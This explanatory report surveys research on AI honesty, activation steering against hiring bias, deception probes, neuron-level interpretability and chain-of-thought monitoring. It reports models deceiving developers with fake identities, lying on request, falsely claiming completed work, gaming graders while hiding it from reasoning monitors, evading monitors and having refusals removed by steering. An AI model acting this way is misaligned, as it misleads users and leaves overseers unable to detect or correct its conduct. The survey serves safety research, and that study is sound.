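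Astra could also be deceptive toward people other than its user. The UK AI Security Institute gave it difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, and its methods included creating fake identities to deceive developers. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it attacked outside projects in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might have acted differently with real targets.

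A model can also become more honest in one way and less honest in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model falsely claims to have completed tasks less often than its predecessors. But it is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows are false when it judges the harm to be low. A developer that measured only false claims of completed work would have recorded an improvement and missed the model's increased willingness to lie on request.

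## Editing a model's internal activity

Honesty training rewards a model for what it writes, so it can miss faults that don't appear in the text. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside, look for faults in the model's activations. If they can find the activations that correspond to race or deception, they can alter them while the model runs or monitor them to flag possible problems.

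### Finding the direction for a concept

For each word or word fragment that a language model reads, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, so text involving a concept produces points further along that direction than text without it.

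The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract averages. Researchers collect two sets of texts that differ as far as possible only in the concept, such as the same job application under a typically Black and a typically White name. They run both sets through the model, average the activations for each, and take the difference:

$$d = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

Dividing $d$ by its length gives a unit vector $u$. The projection $v \cdot u$ is then the position of any new activation $v$ along that direction. Alternatively, researchers can train a probe to tell the two sets apart and use its weights as the direction.

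Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, describe three ways to use a direction once it is known:

- **Adding** it, $v' = v + \alpha d$, makes the model behave as if the concept were more present, or less present if $\alpha$ is negative.
- **Removing** it, $v' = v - (v \cdot u)\,u$, sets the projection to zero.
- **Shifting** it to a neutral value $b$, $v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$, sets the projection to $b$ whatever it was before.

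Karvonen and Marks set the neutral value at the midpoint between the two groups' average projections. If résumés from one group average 2.0 on the race direction and those from the other average 1.0, the neutral value is 1.5. The edit then moves a résumé at 2.3 down by 0.8 and one at 0.9 up by 0.6. Every résumé ends up at 1.5 along this direction and keeps its position along all directions at right angles to it.

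Removal would have put both résumés at 0, well below the average of either group. A model may handle such unfamiliar activations badly. In early trials, removing the race and gender directions left Google's Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, although two other models still could. Karvonen and Marks suspect that Gemma 3 was more sensitive because its activations are unusually large.

### Hiring decisions with realistic prompts

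Earlier studies had found that telling language models not to discriminate was enough to make them treat job applicants equally. Karvonen and Marks tested whether this held in more realistic conditions. They gave models pairs of applications that differed only in the race or gender suggested by the name, and compared how often each group got an interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

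With simple prompts, the instructions kept the gaps close to zero. The researchers then added a real company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then showed gaps of up to 12%. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2% to 11%. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6–9% when the prompt described Meta.

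It was hard to predict which prompts would cause problems. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering closed the gap in the Meta test, but it returned once they also had to be highly selective. Their written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

The gaps consistently favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. They were about as large after the researchers deleted the passages praising diversity from Meta's page, so those passages don't appear to explain the preference. The dialect studies found the opposite bias, but Llama 3's bias also reversed slightly when names made race unmistakable. Alignment training may therefore overcorrect when a prompt clearly identifies a group and leave prejudice in place when it doesn't, as when dialect is the only cue.

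To close the gaps, Karvonen and Marks computed race and gender directions from an existing set of invented decision scenarios. In four open models, they shifted the activations to the midpoint along these directions, at every layer and every word. The gaps fell below 2.5% in all cases and below 1% in most. The test used real résumés rather than the invented scenarios, so the edit had not simply been fitted to the test.

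Another experiment makes it more likely that the directions track race rather than just a set of names. The researchers added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés, using either historically Black colleges (Howard and Morehouse) or Georgetown and Emory. Models favored the graduates of the Black colleges, and the same edit removed most of the difference. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also suggests prestige and region, but a direction derived from names is unlikely to capture those.

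They measured the cost in general ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | −0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | −1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | −3.7 |

The loss is negligible for two of the models. The smallest model loses nearly four points, which is more serious and might persuade an employer to choose a different model. The edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8% in settings that had shown no bias beforehand.

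This is some of the better evidence for any method of reducing a present harm, because the study measured decisions about whole résumés rather than word associations. It still fell short of a real hiring process, since most prompts lacked job descriptions and the study covered only Black and White candidates and men and women. The edit also requires access to a model's activations, so if an employer rents a commercial model over the internet, the developer would have to apply it.

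### Why more awareness of race can also reduce bias

Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by neutralizing race in the activations, while Sun and colleagues reduced implicit bias in Llama 3 by making race more prominent in the activations. Both results can hold because the bias arose differently in the two tests.

In the word-pairing test, Llama 3 seems to have read "black" and "white" as colors, so its caution about race affected its answers only when the researchers put race back into the activations. In the hiring test, the names already indicated race, and the model's representation of race influenced a decision it should not have affected. Neutralizing the direction removed much of that influence.

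Neither study tested its repair in the other's setting, but if this explanation is correct, either repair could backfire there. Neutralizing race in the pairing test would suppress the signal that triggers the model's caution but might not remove the association between the color black and guilt. Emphasizing race in the hiring test could widen the gap.

Job applications written in dialect are a difficult intermediate case, because the text implies race without stating it. The college experiment is some evidence that the midpoint edit would work on them too. But a model may also associate the dialect directly with laziness or low status, and editing the race direction might not change that association.

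### Measuring the side effects

Karvonen and Marks checked exam scores and acceptance rates, which are weak evidence of whether an edited model flatters people more or refuses fewer dangerous requests. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured such changes systematically in *SteeringSafety*. Steering means changing a model's behavior by altering its activations while it runs. They tested five steering methods on three small models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

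Two of the methods remove a direction or shift it to a reference value, and the other three add one. The reference value was the average of one group, not the midpoint. The researchers tried to reduce explicit bias, implicit bias and two kinds of hallucination (contradicting a supplied text, and making unsupported claims). They also removed the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, to see how easily an attacker could do so. After each edit, they tested all nine kinds of behavior in the benchmark, which also include reasoning, truthfulness, moral and political judgment, and social behaviors such as sycophancy.

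Let $y_d$ be a model's score on dataset $d$ before steering, from 0 to 1, and $y'_d$ its score afterwards. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, averaged over the set $P_{\text{main}}$ of target datasets:

$$\text{Effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|P_{\text{main}}|}\sum_{d \in P_{\text{main}}} \frac{y'_d - y_d}{1 - y_d}$$

Raising a score from 0.80 to 0.85 closes a quarter of the distance to a perfect score, so the effectiveness is 0.25. The same gain from a starting score of 0.40 closes only a twelfth of the distance.

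Entanglement is the change an intervention causes in behaviors it was not aimed at. Siu and colleagues take the differences on all the other datasets, $P_{\text{ood}}$, square them, average the squares and take the square root:

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{ood}}|}\sum_{d \in P_{\text{ood}}} (y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

Suppose an edit against bias changes four other scores by +0.03, −0.10, 0 and −0.02. The squares of these changes are 0.0009, 0.0100, 0 and 0.0004. Their average is 0.002825, and the square root of that is about 0.053. Nearly all of it comes from the drop of 0.10, because squaring gives large changes much more weight than small ones.

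Squaring also discards the direction of each change. An edit that improved one score by 0.10 and another by 0.02 but lowered a third by 0.03 would also have an entanglement of 0.053. This is a drawback for anyone looking for shared fixes, because if an edit against bias also made a model less deceptive, the formula would count that benefit as entanglement. They would need the individual changes, which Siu and colleagues also publish.

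Their results suggest that steering one behavior often changes others. Reasoning was stable, with entanglement below 2%. Social behaviors and moral and political judgment changed most, by more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. In the worst case, a social behavior deteriorated by 76%. Edits meant to reduce hallucination moved political opinions by as much as 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another.

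Some side effects were themselves safety failures. Steering Llama against one kind of hallucination made it answer some harmful requests, greatly increased its explicit bias and worsened its moral judgments. Reducing implicit bias in Qwen could increase explicit bias.

Edits against bias were also weak, with effectiveness below 20%, perhaps because the models already scored well. Some of these edits still had a high ratio of effectiveness to entanglement, which Siu and colleagues use to compare methods. This ratio is inflated for bias edits because effectiveness is measured relative to the remaining room for improvement, while entanglement is not. For example, a gain of two points on a score of 90% counts as 0.20, but a loss of two points elsewhere counts as 0.02.

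The edits that removed refusal were the strongest, exceeding 50% effectiveness in two of the three models. Anyone who downloads an open model can make this change. Siu and colleagues did not test strengthening the refusal direction because doing so is known to make models refuse everything. The evidence that steering helps attackers misuse models is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps defenders prevent misuse.

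### Steering only when a detector fires

Side effects matter less if the edit is off most of the time. In conditional steering, the program compares the activations for each prompt with a reference pattern and applies the edit only if they are similar enough. Siu and colleagues found that this usually kept the intended effect and caused less entanglement than applying the strongest edit to every prompt. It did poorly at reducing bias, because prompts about bias looked too much like ordinary ones, so the edit switched on when it shouldn't have.

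Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, used a graded version. In the notation used above, their edit to an activation $v$ is

$$v' = v + \alpha_1 p_1 u_1 + \alpha_2 p_2 u_2$$

The direction $u_1$ points away from hallucination and $u_2$ points away from sycophancy, while $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the maximum strength of each. Two detectors output $p_1$ and $p_2$, which range from 0 to 1 and indicate whether the user is making a false claim or applying pressure. When both are 0, the model runs unchanged.

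Without steering, a 4-billion-parameter medical model gave in during 570 of 600 conversations in which a user kept pressing a false claim. With steering, it held out longer in 551 of those 570. In one case, a record gave a blood value of 4.2 mmol/L, but the user insisted that it was 6.2. The unsteered model agreed and recommended calcium gluconate, while the steered model kept to the recorded value and advised against the drug.

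The model held out longer but could still give in, and another language model judged its answers. Doctors also press the point when they have spotted a genuine error, so the detectors have to let legitimate corrections through. Even so, the method greatly reduces a dangerous form of flattery without any retraining.

### Persona directions

Of the concepts researchers have looked for, character traits come closest to connecting present harms with catastrophic risk. One example is the "toxic persona" pattern that OpenAI linked to emergent misalignment. Editing the direction for a bad character could in principle reduce both sycophancy and more dangerous behavior.

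Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, studied how well such directions work for 50 traits and identities in Llama 3.1 8B. For each, they wrote five prompts encouraging it and five discouraging it, paired the prompts with 20 questions, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations at layer 15. They then added this difference to the model's activations at various strengths, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100.

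| | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned traits, such as deception and manipulation | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering could bring out a disposition about as well as an instruction, but it was bad at anything requiring specific knowledge. It increased hallucination by over 60 points more than prompting did, and it also had strong effects on power seeking and sycophancy. Bas and Novak see this as a possible means of attack.

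Editing severely damaged the answers. Their average relevance to the question was 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompted models, and their average coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88. These averages appear to include editing strengths well beyond the useful range. Traits were strongest at low to moderate strengths, but quality fell steadily as strength increased, even at low settings. A careful user would therefore get better answers than the averages suggest but would still lose some quality.

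The distance between the two groups of examples had essentially no correlation with whether a direction worked (−0.045), so developers would have to test every direction separately. Bas and Novak also only pushed the model toward bad traits. Pulling a misaligned model away from those traits matters more for safety, and it might not work even where pushing toward them does.

### Reading deception from activations

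A direction can also serve as a detector, without changing the model. This could help reduce catastrophic risk because a scheming model controls what it writes but may have less control over its activations. Detection also takes little computing power. In earlier work on recognizing high-stakes conversations, a probe rivaled specially trained language-model monitors with as little as a millionth of the computation.

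Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as its AUROC, which is the probability that it scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B. They told the model it was either an honest or a deceptive assistant, then had it process the beginning of a true statement. The statement was the same in both cases, so the probes could distinguish them only by the effect of the instruction. On new examples of the same type, three of the five probes scored a perfect 1.000.

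The probes did much worse on unfamiliar material, scoring between 0.57 and 0.72 across two other sets of deceptive conversations. Nearly all did well on the set that, like the training data, paired identical answers with different instructions. On a set where characters had a reason to lie and the honest and deceptive answers differed, the best probe reached only 0.706, so it would rank about three in ten pairs in the wrong order.

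A 2025 Apollo Research probe on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.964 on the same role-playing set. Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most plausible reason for the difference. But in one of their own sources, McKenzie and colleagues applied the same high-stakes probe to models with 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters, and it scored 0.887, 0.913 and 0.916. If deception probes behave similarly, size accounts for only a small part of the gap, and the choice of training examples or layer matters more than the comparison suggests.

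Bajwa and Poesio also found that a direction that detects deception well may be poor at changing it. Trained probes were best at detecting deception, while simple differences of averages were best for steering. The pattern reversed for sycophancy. Even the best steering directions mostly changed the model's judgments of whether the assistant in a conversation was deceptive. They changed the deceptiveness of the model's own writing by at most 1.4 points on a ten-point scale.

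*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on tasks closer to real use. Its benchmark has 477 everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, each with some pressure to mislead, such as a broken file or a message from a supposed authority. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label but couldn't read the attachment. It created a text file, gave it the original filename and told the user it had sent the printable label. The nine models misled the user in 0% (Claude Opus 5) to about 25% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of judged runs.

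The researchers trained separate probes for false statements, concealment and evasive wording. The probe for false statements achieved an AUROC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect, but a monitor's practical value depends on how much it catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

| False alarms per harmless turn | False statements caught | Any of the three kinds caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
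| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

AUROC averages over all alarm thresholds, including many that nobody would use. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a company whose agents take a million harmless turns a day would get 10,000 false alarms, and the probe would miss four out of five false reports. At 5%, the probe catches every false report but raises 50,000 false alarms. That many could be acceptable if a slower and more accurate monitor checked every alarm, but not if people had to. The percentages are imprecise because the test contained only 37 runs with false statements.

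A more basic problem is that the probes read one model's activations as it processes a transcript of another model's deception. The agents were Google's Gemini models, whose activations are not public, so Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash. This may be good enough for detecting false reports to customers, because the transcript contradicts them. But it loses the main advantage of using activations to detect scheming, because a plan that Gemini kept out of the transcript would not be in GLM's input.

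Deception may also take several forms that need to be detected separately. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for separate probes for different kinds of deception, which is consistent with the poor transfer that Bajwa and Poesio saw. A company can build probes for the kinds of lies its customers already complain about, but to detect scheming it would have to guess what form the deception will take.

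Some newer techniques don't require choosing in advance what to look for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes one, developed at Anthropic, that lists the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, including ones that never appear in its output. An auditor could use it to notice a problem that nobody had thought to build a probe for.

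### The dispute over single neurons

Researchers only need directions if they can't understand smaller parts of a model on their own. The smallest candidates are neurons, the units in certain layers that each output one number. Many researchers gave up on neurons because the same one often responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each neuron. Researchers therefore trained second models, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

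In 2026, several groups challenged this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explaining a computation took no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features. In October, Nick Cammarata made a stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped establish the older view, now thinks researchers misread the original evidence. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

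On this account, most apparent mixtures arise because neurons come to respond to related patterns as the model learns. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters together. Cammarata describes the audits as preliminary and says the percentages depend on the weakest activation counted and on what qualifies as one job. An automated project that Cammarata started in 2023 had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, so the results depend heavily on the choice of tools and criteria.

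Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) supplied more systematic evidence from Goodfire in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in a Qwen model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given short descriptions of neurons, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, though the test was fairly easy because the alternative passages were random text. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

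The main published objection concerns scale. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the LessWrong contributor inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off experiment on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word fragment but a greater number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Reading every neuron is therefore still far from understanding what a large model is doing. The repeated experiment did not test the 90% estimate itself. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another contributor, testingthewaters (2026), notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs.

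In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reported related work from Anthropic that examined what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely in response to questions about password cracking, for the program John the Ripper, and questions about the Gospels, for the evangelist. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron seems to respond to an arbitrary mixture of topics. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This only partly supports Cammarata, because a neuron could serve different functions on different occasions without adding two unrelated concepts at once.

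The dispute affects how to interpret entanglement, in which an edit to one behavior disturbs others. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as one possible cause, since unrelated concepts would share the same neurons. That explanation is less convincing if most neurons each represent only one concept. Side effects could still occur, because a direction usually involves many neurons, and an edit that is right for most of them may be wrong for some. In that case, editing a few well-understood neurons might be more precise than editing a direction.

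There is some evidence that neurons are useful in this way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons could steer open models about as well as trained directions. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had hidden in fine-tuned models, such as backdoors (bad behavior set off by a secret trigger) and emergent misalignment.

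The same work exposed a weakness in unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had supposedly unlearned facts useful for cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model that only hides the knowledge would fail a quiz on hacking and so look safe, but someone who got around the block might still recover the facts.

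## Monitoring what models write as they reason

Unlike activations, a chain of thought is already in ordinary language, so a developer who wants to know why an agent deleted a file can often read the reason. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a unique opportunity for AI safety because a monitor can look for the intent to misbehave as well as the misbehavior itself. They also warned that monitoring misses some misbehavior and that developers' decisions could make it less effective.

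### How a monitor works

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually another language model. The developer gives it a description of the behavior to look for, along with the agent's written reasoning and often its actions, such as commands and messages. The monitor returns a verdict or a score for how suspicious the record looks.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), overseers may need to detect mistakes and unauthorized actions or strategies. When a monitor flags something in a model's reasoning, it can trigger an automated safeguard, such as blocking an action, or send the case to a person for review. Automated screening of users' requests looks for people who ask for something dangerous, but a reasoning monitor can also catch an agent that misbehaves on an innocent request.

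Suppose a coding agent changes a configuration file so that a set of tests stops early and reports success. The change alone might look like routine maintenance. If the agent has written in its reasoning that it cannot fix the bug and will skip the tests instead, a monitor that reads this reasoning has much clearer evidence of cheating.

A monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions, 100 of which involve serious misbehavior. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. Raising the threshold for flagging a session would reduce false alarms but miss more of the bad sessions.

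Reading a model's reasoning affects both false alarms and misses. A model may consider a shortcut and reject it, which could cause a false alarm unless the monitor also checks what the model did. Misses are harder to fix, because if the reasoning leaves out what actually led to the model's behavior, even a better monitor may find nothing in it.

### Reasoning that causes an answer and reasoning that accompanies it

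A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can complete before it writes something. On a long problem, it can write down intermediate results and use them in later steps, so the text becomes part of the computation.

For example, a model might multiply 47 by 86 by writing that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, then adding them to get 4,042. If a researcher changes 282 to 292 and the model then answers 4,052, the written step helped cause the answer. If the model still answers 4,042, it may have worked out the product in its activations without using the written step.

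Researchers call reasoning faithful when it reflects what led to the answer. Reasoning that influences an answer can still be unfaithful if it leaves out something else that mattered. For example, a model might correctly write that a job applicant lacks a qualification and lower the applicant's score for that reason, without mentioning that the applicant's background affected how much the missing qualification counted.

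Removing the remarks about being tested from o3's reasoning led it to take more covert actions, so the remarks did affect its behavior. But editing a sentence only tests the effect of that sentence, and cannot reveal a motive that the model never wrote down.

### Written explanations in hiring

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether explaining a decision makes it fairer. They had a language model write a neutral résumé for each of 100 job descriptions from Singapore, then made 40 more versions of each résumé by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with a particular group. The groups combined four ethnicities (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian) with two genders. The résumés had no names, and the qualifications for each job stayed the same.

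Language models could identify ethnicity and gender almost perfectly from the added details. Languages alone revealed ethnicity, while activities and hobbies mostly revealed gender.

Eighteen models then assessed the résumés in two ways. In a direct comparison, a model chose between a version with added details and the neutral one, or declared a tie. In a shortlisting test, it scored all 41 versions from 1 to 100, and a group succeeded on a job if any of its résumés received the top score. In one form of each test, the models gave only their decision, and in the other they first wrote an explanation of two or three sentences.

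If $w_g$ is group $g$'s success rate, the gap between groups is

$$\text{gap} = \max_g w_g - \min_g w_g$$

A gap of 0.065 means the best-treated group succeeded 6.5 percentage points more often than the worst-treated one. The study also measured how far the average success rate was from the ideal, which was winning half of the direct comparisons or receiving a top score for every job.

| Average across 18 models | Without explanation | With explanation |
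|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups, direct comparison | 0.065 | 0.072 |
| Gap between groups, shortlisting | 0.063 | 0.072 |
| Distance from ideal, direct comparison | 0.201 | 0.222 |
| Distance from ideal, shortlisting | 0.702 | 0.759 |

All four averages were slightly worse with explanations, but some models improved and others got worse. None of the statistical tests, which were based on how many models changed in each direction, showed a consistent effect. With 18 models, about 13 or 14 would have to change in the same direction for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The explanations therefore did not reliably reduce the bias, and the evidence that they increased it is weak.

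The gap between groups is the better measure of discrimination. The distance from the ideal can be large even when a model treats every group alike, for instance if it scores all résumés that list hobbies higher than those that don't. The shortlisting test is also very strict, because an applicant can miss the top score by a single point.

The groups ranked in a fairly consistent order across models, with or without explanations. Chinese men most often ranked first, and Indian and Malay women tended to rank near the bottom. Tan and colleagues used invented résumés with stereotypical details, so their figures measure how sensitive the models are to such cues, not how often employers' systems discriminate.

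These measures assess the models' decisions, so they don't show whether a reader could have found the bias in the explanations. The earlier hiring study, in which the models' reasoning never mentioned race or gender, suggests a monitor would often have nothing to flag. Tan and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding that a chain of thought can rationalize a biased decision without revealing its cause.

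Bias is probably hard to catch with this kind of monitoring because it requires no plan. A model can score one applicant slightly lower than another without any extra step that it would need to write down. An auditor can find the difference more directly by changing irrelevant details and comparing the decisions, as Tan and colleagues did.

Monitors may be better at catching false statements to users. In *Trilemma*, some agents noted in their reasoning that a claim would be a contradiction, then made it anyway. A monitor could have flagged that reasoning before the message went out.

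### Catching models that game their grading

Reward hacking often requires an agent to notice a weakness in the grading, work out how to exploit it and write the code. That leaves more for a monitor to find than when a model gives a job applicant a slightly lower score.

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI tested chain-of-thought monitoring on coding tasks with a reasoning model of the same class as o3-mini. A second model that read the chain of thought detected reward hacking far more effectively than one that saw only the actions and outputs. GPT-4o worked well as the monitor even though it was weaker than the model it monitored. This matters for catastrophic risk because developers might have to supervise a highly capable model with an older one that they trust more.

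The researchers also used the monitor during training, penalizing the model when its reasoning revealed an exploit. A little of this training made the model more capable and better behaved, but after more of it, the model learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning while still hacking at a significant rate. This was part of the reason the monitor raised fewer alarms.

A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by not gaming the task or by gaming it without saying so in the reasoning. If gaming scores well and solving the task honestly is difficult, the second option may earn more reward.

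The formula for preference training, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, also describes this case. Suppose a model starts with 80% honest attempts, 15% gaming that it mentions and 5% gaming that it doesn't. Honest attempts earn 0.5, because many fail, and successful gaming earns 1. A penalty of 1 for mentioning the gaming reduces the reward for gaming that the model mentions to 0.

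| | Honest attempts | Open gaming | Silent gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| Pressure 2, with penalty | 80.7% | 5.6% | 13.7% |
| Pressure 5, with penalty | 56.3% | 0.9% | 42.9% |

At low pressure, open gaming falls by almost two-thirds and total gaming also falls slightly. At high pressure, total gaming rises from 20% to about 44%, but open gaming nearly disappears, so the developer might think the problem is solved.

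Without the penalty, gaming would be more common at pressure 5, occurring in about 75% of attempts, but the model would mention it in three-quarters of those cases. If a monitor blocked every exploit the model openly described, gaming it didn't mention would get through in about 19% of attempts, compared with 43% for the model trained with the penalty. In this invented example, it is better to use the monitor to block exploits than to train the model against the monitor.

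### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026, Google reported a training run in which it penalized a model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the run to explain why Google does not penalize what its models write as they reason.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. A developer who looked only at those words might have concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

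But characteristics associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that read only the reasoning and caught every hack mentioned there would have caught about 89% of hacks at the start and 64% at the end.

If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have increased from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. That is a much smaller decrease than the 61% for vocabulary, so perhaps the model also used fewer such words when it did mention a hack.

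In a similar run that Google used for comparison, training had no access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions. It is less clear that the penalty increased hacking itself, since training against a flawed grader can increase hacking without any penalty on the reasoning.

One small run can't establish how large the effect would be in a leading model. But the accident's result is consistent with OpenAI's earlier experiment, and because nobody at Google was trying to make the model hide anything, it is better evidence about ordinary development than a test designed to produce concealment.

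A rule meant to reduce a present harm could have the same effect. Suppose a developer finds that a model's reasoning about job applicants sometimes mentions their ethnicity, and penalizes every mention. The model might learn to ignore ethnicity, or only to stop mentioning it. In the second case, applicants would be no better off, and auditors would lose evidence of the discrimination. If the model also began to leave things out when reasoning about other subjects, monitoring for scheming would become less reliable. No study here tests whether the habit would spread this way, but developers should check for it after any such change.

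It is safer to penalize what the model does, provided the developer can detect it without reading the reasoning. For hiring, the developer could reward the model for making the same decision on résumés that differ only in irrelevant details. For reward hacking, the developer could use the monitor's alarms to find weaknesses in the grading program and fix them. Even this puts some indirect pressure on the reasoning, because the same model produces both the reasoning and the actions.

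### Why newer models are harder to monitor

Monitoring may become less effective as models improve, even if developers avoid penalizing the reasoning. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, predicted this after interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and other organizations. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reported that many of the properties monitors depend on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

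One of these properties is a model's need to write out its working. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The previous best was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics problems are only a rough guide to how complicated a deception a model could plan without writing anything. Still, the chain of thought becomes less reliable for monitoring if a model can do more of its reasoning without it.

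Another question is how much control a model has over its written reasoning. AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, and recent models did this better than older ones. They still struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The result shows that models can omit content on request, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in ordinary use.

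AISI also found that recent models got past action-only monitors more often than earlier models did. This makes it more important to keep models' reasoning readable, since actions alone may reveal less.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, examined where these changes come from. As proxies for how easily a monitor can read a model's intentions, it measured how well the model reasons without writing and how well it can control what it writes. Pretrained models became better at reasoning without writing as they became better at predicting text.

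The usual measure of this prediction is perplexity. For a text of $N$ word fragments, where the model gave the $i$-th correct fragment the probability $p_i$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely fragments of text. Lower perplexity is better, and developers pretrain models largely to lower it. Models' improvement at unwritten reasoning therefore comes from the same progress that makes them more useful, and would be hard to prevent without giving up some of that progress.

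Some architectural changes also improved models' unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Developers have more choice about these, although reinforcement learning is central to making reasoning models. Wang, Low and colleagues call both proxies imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

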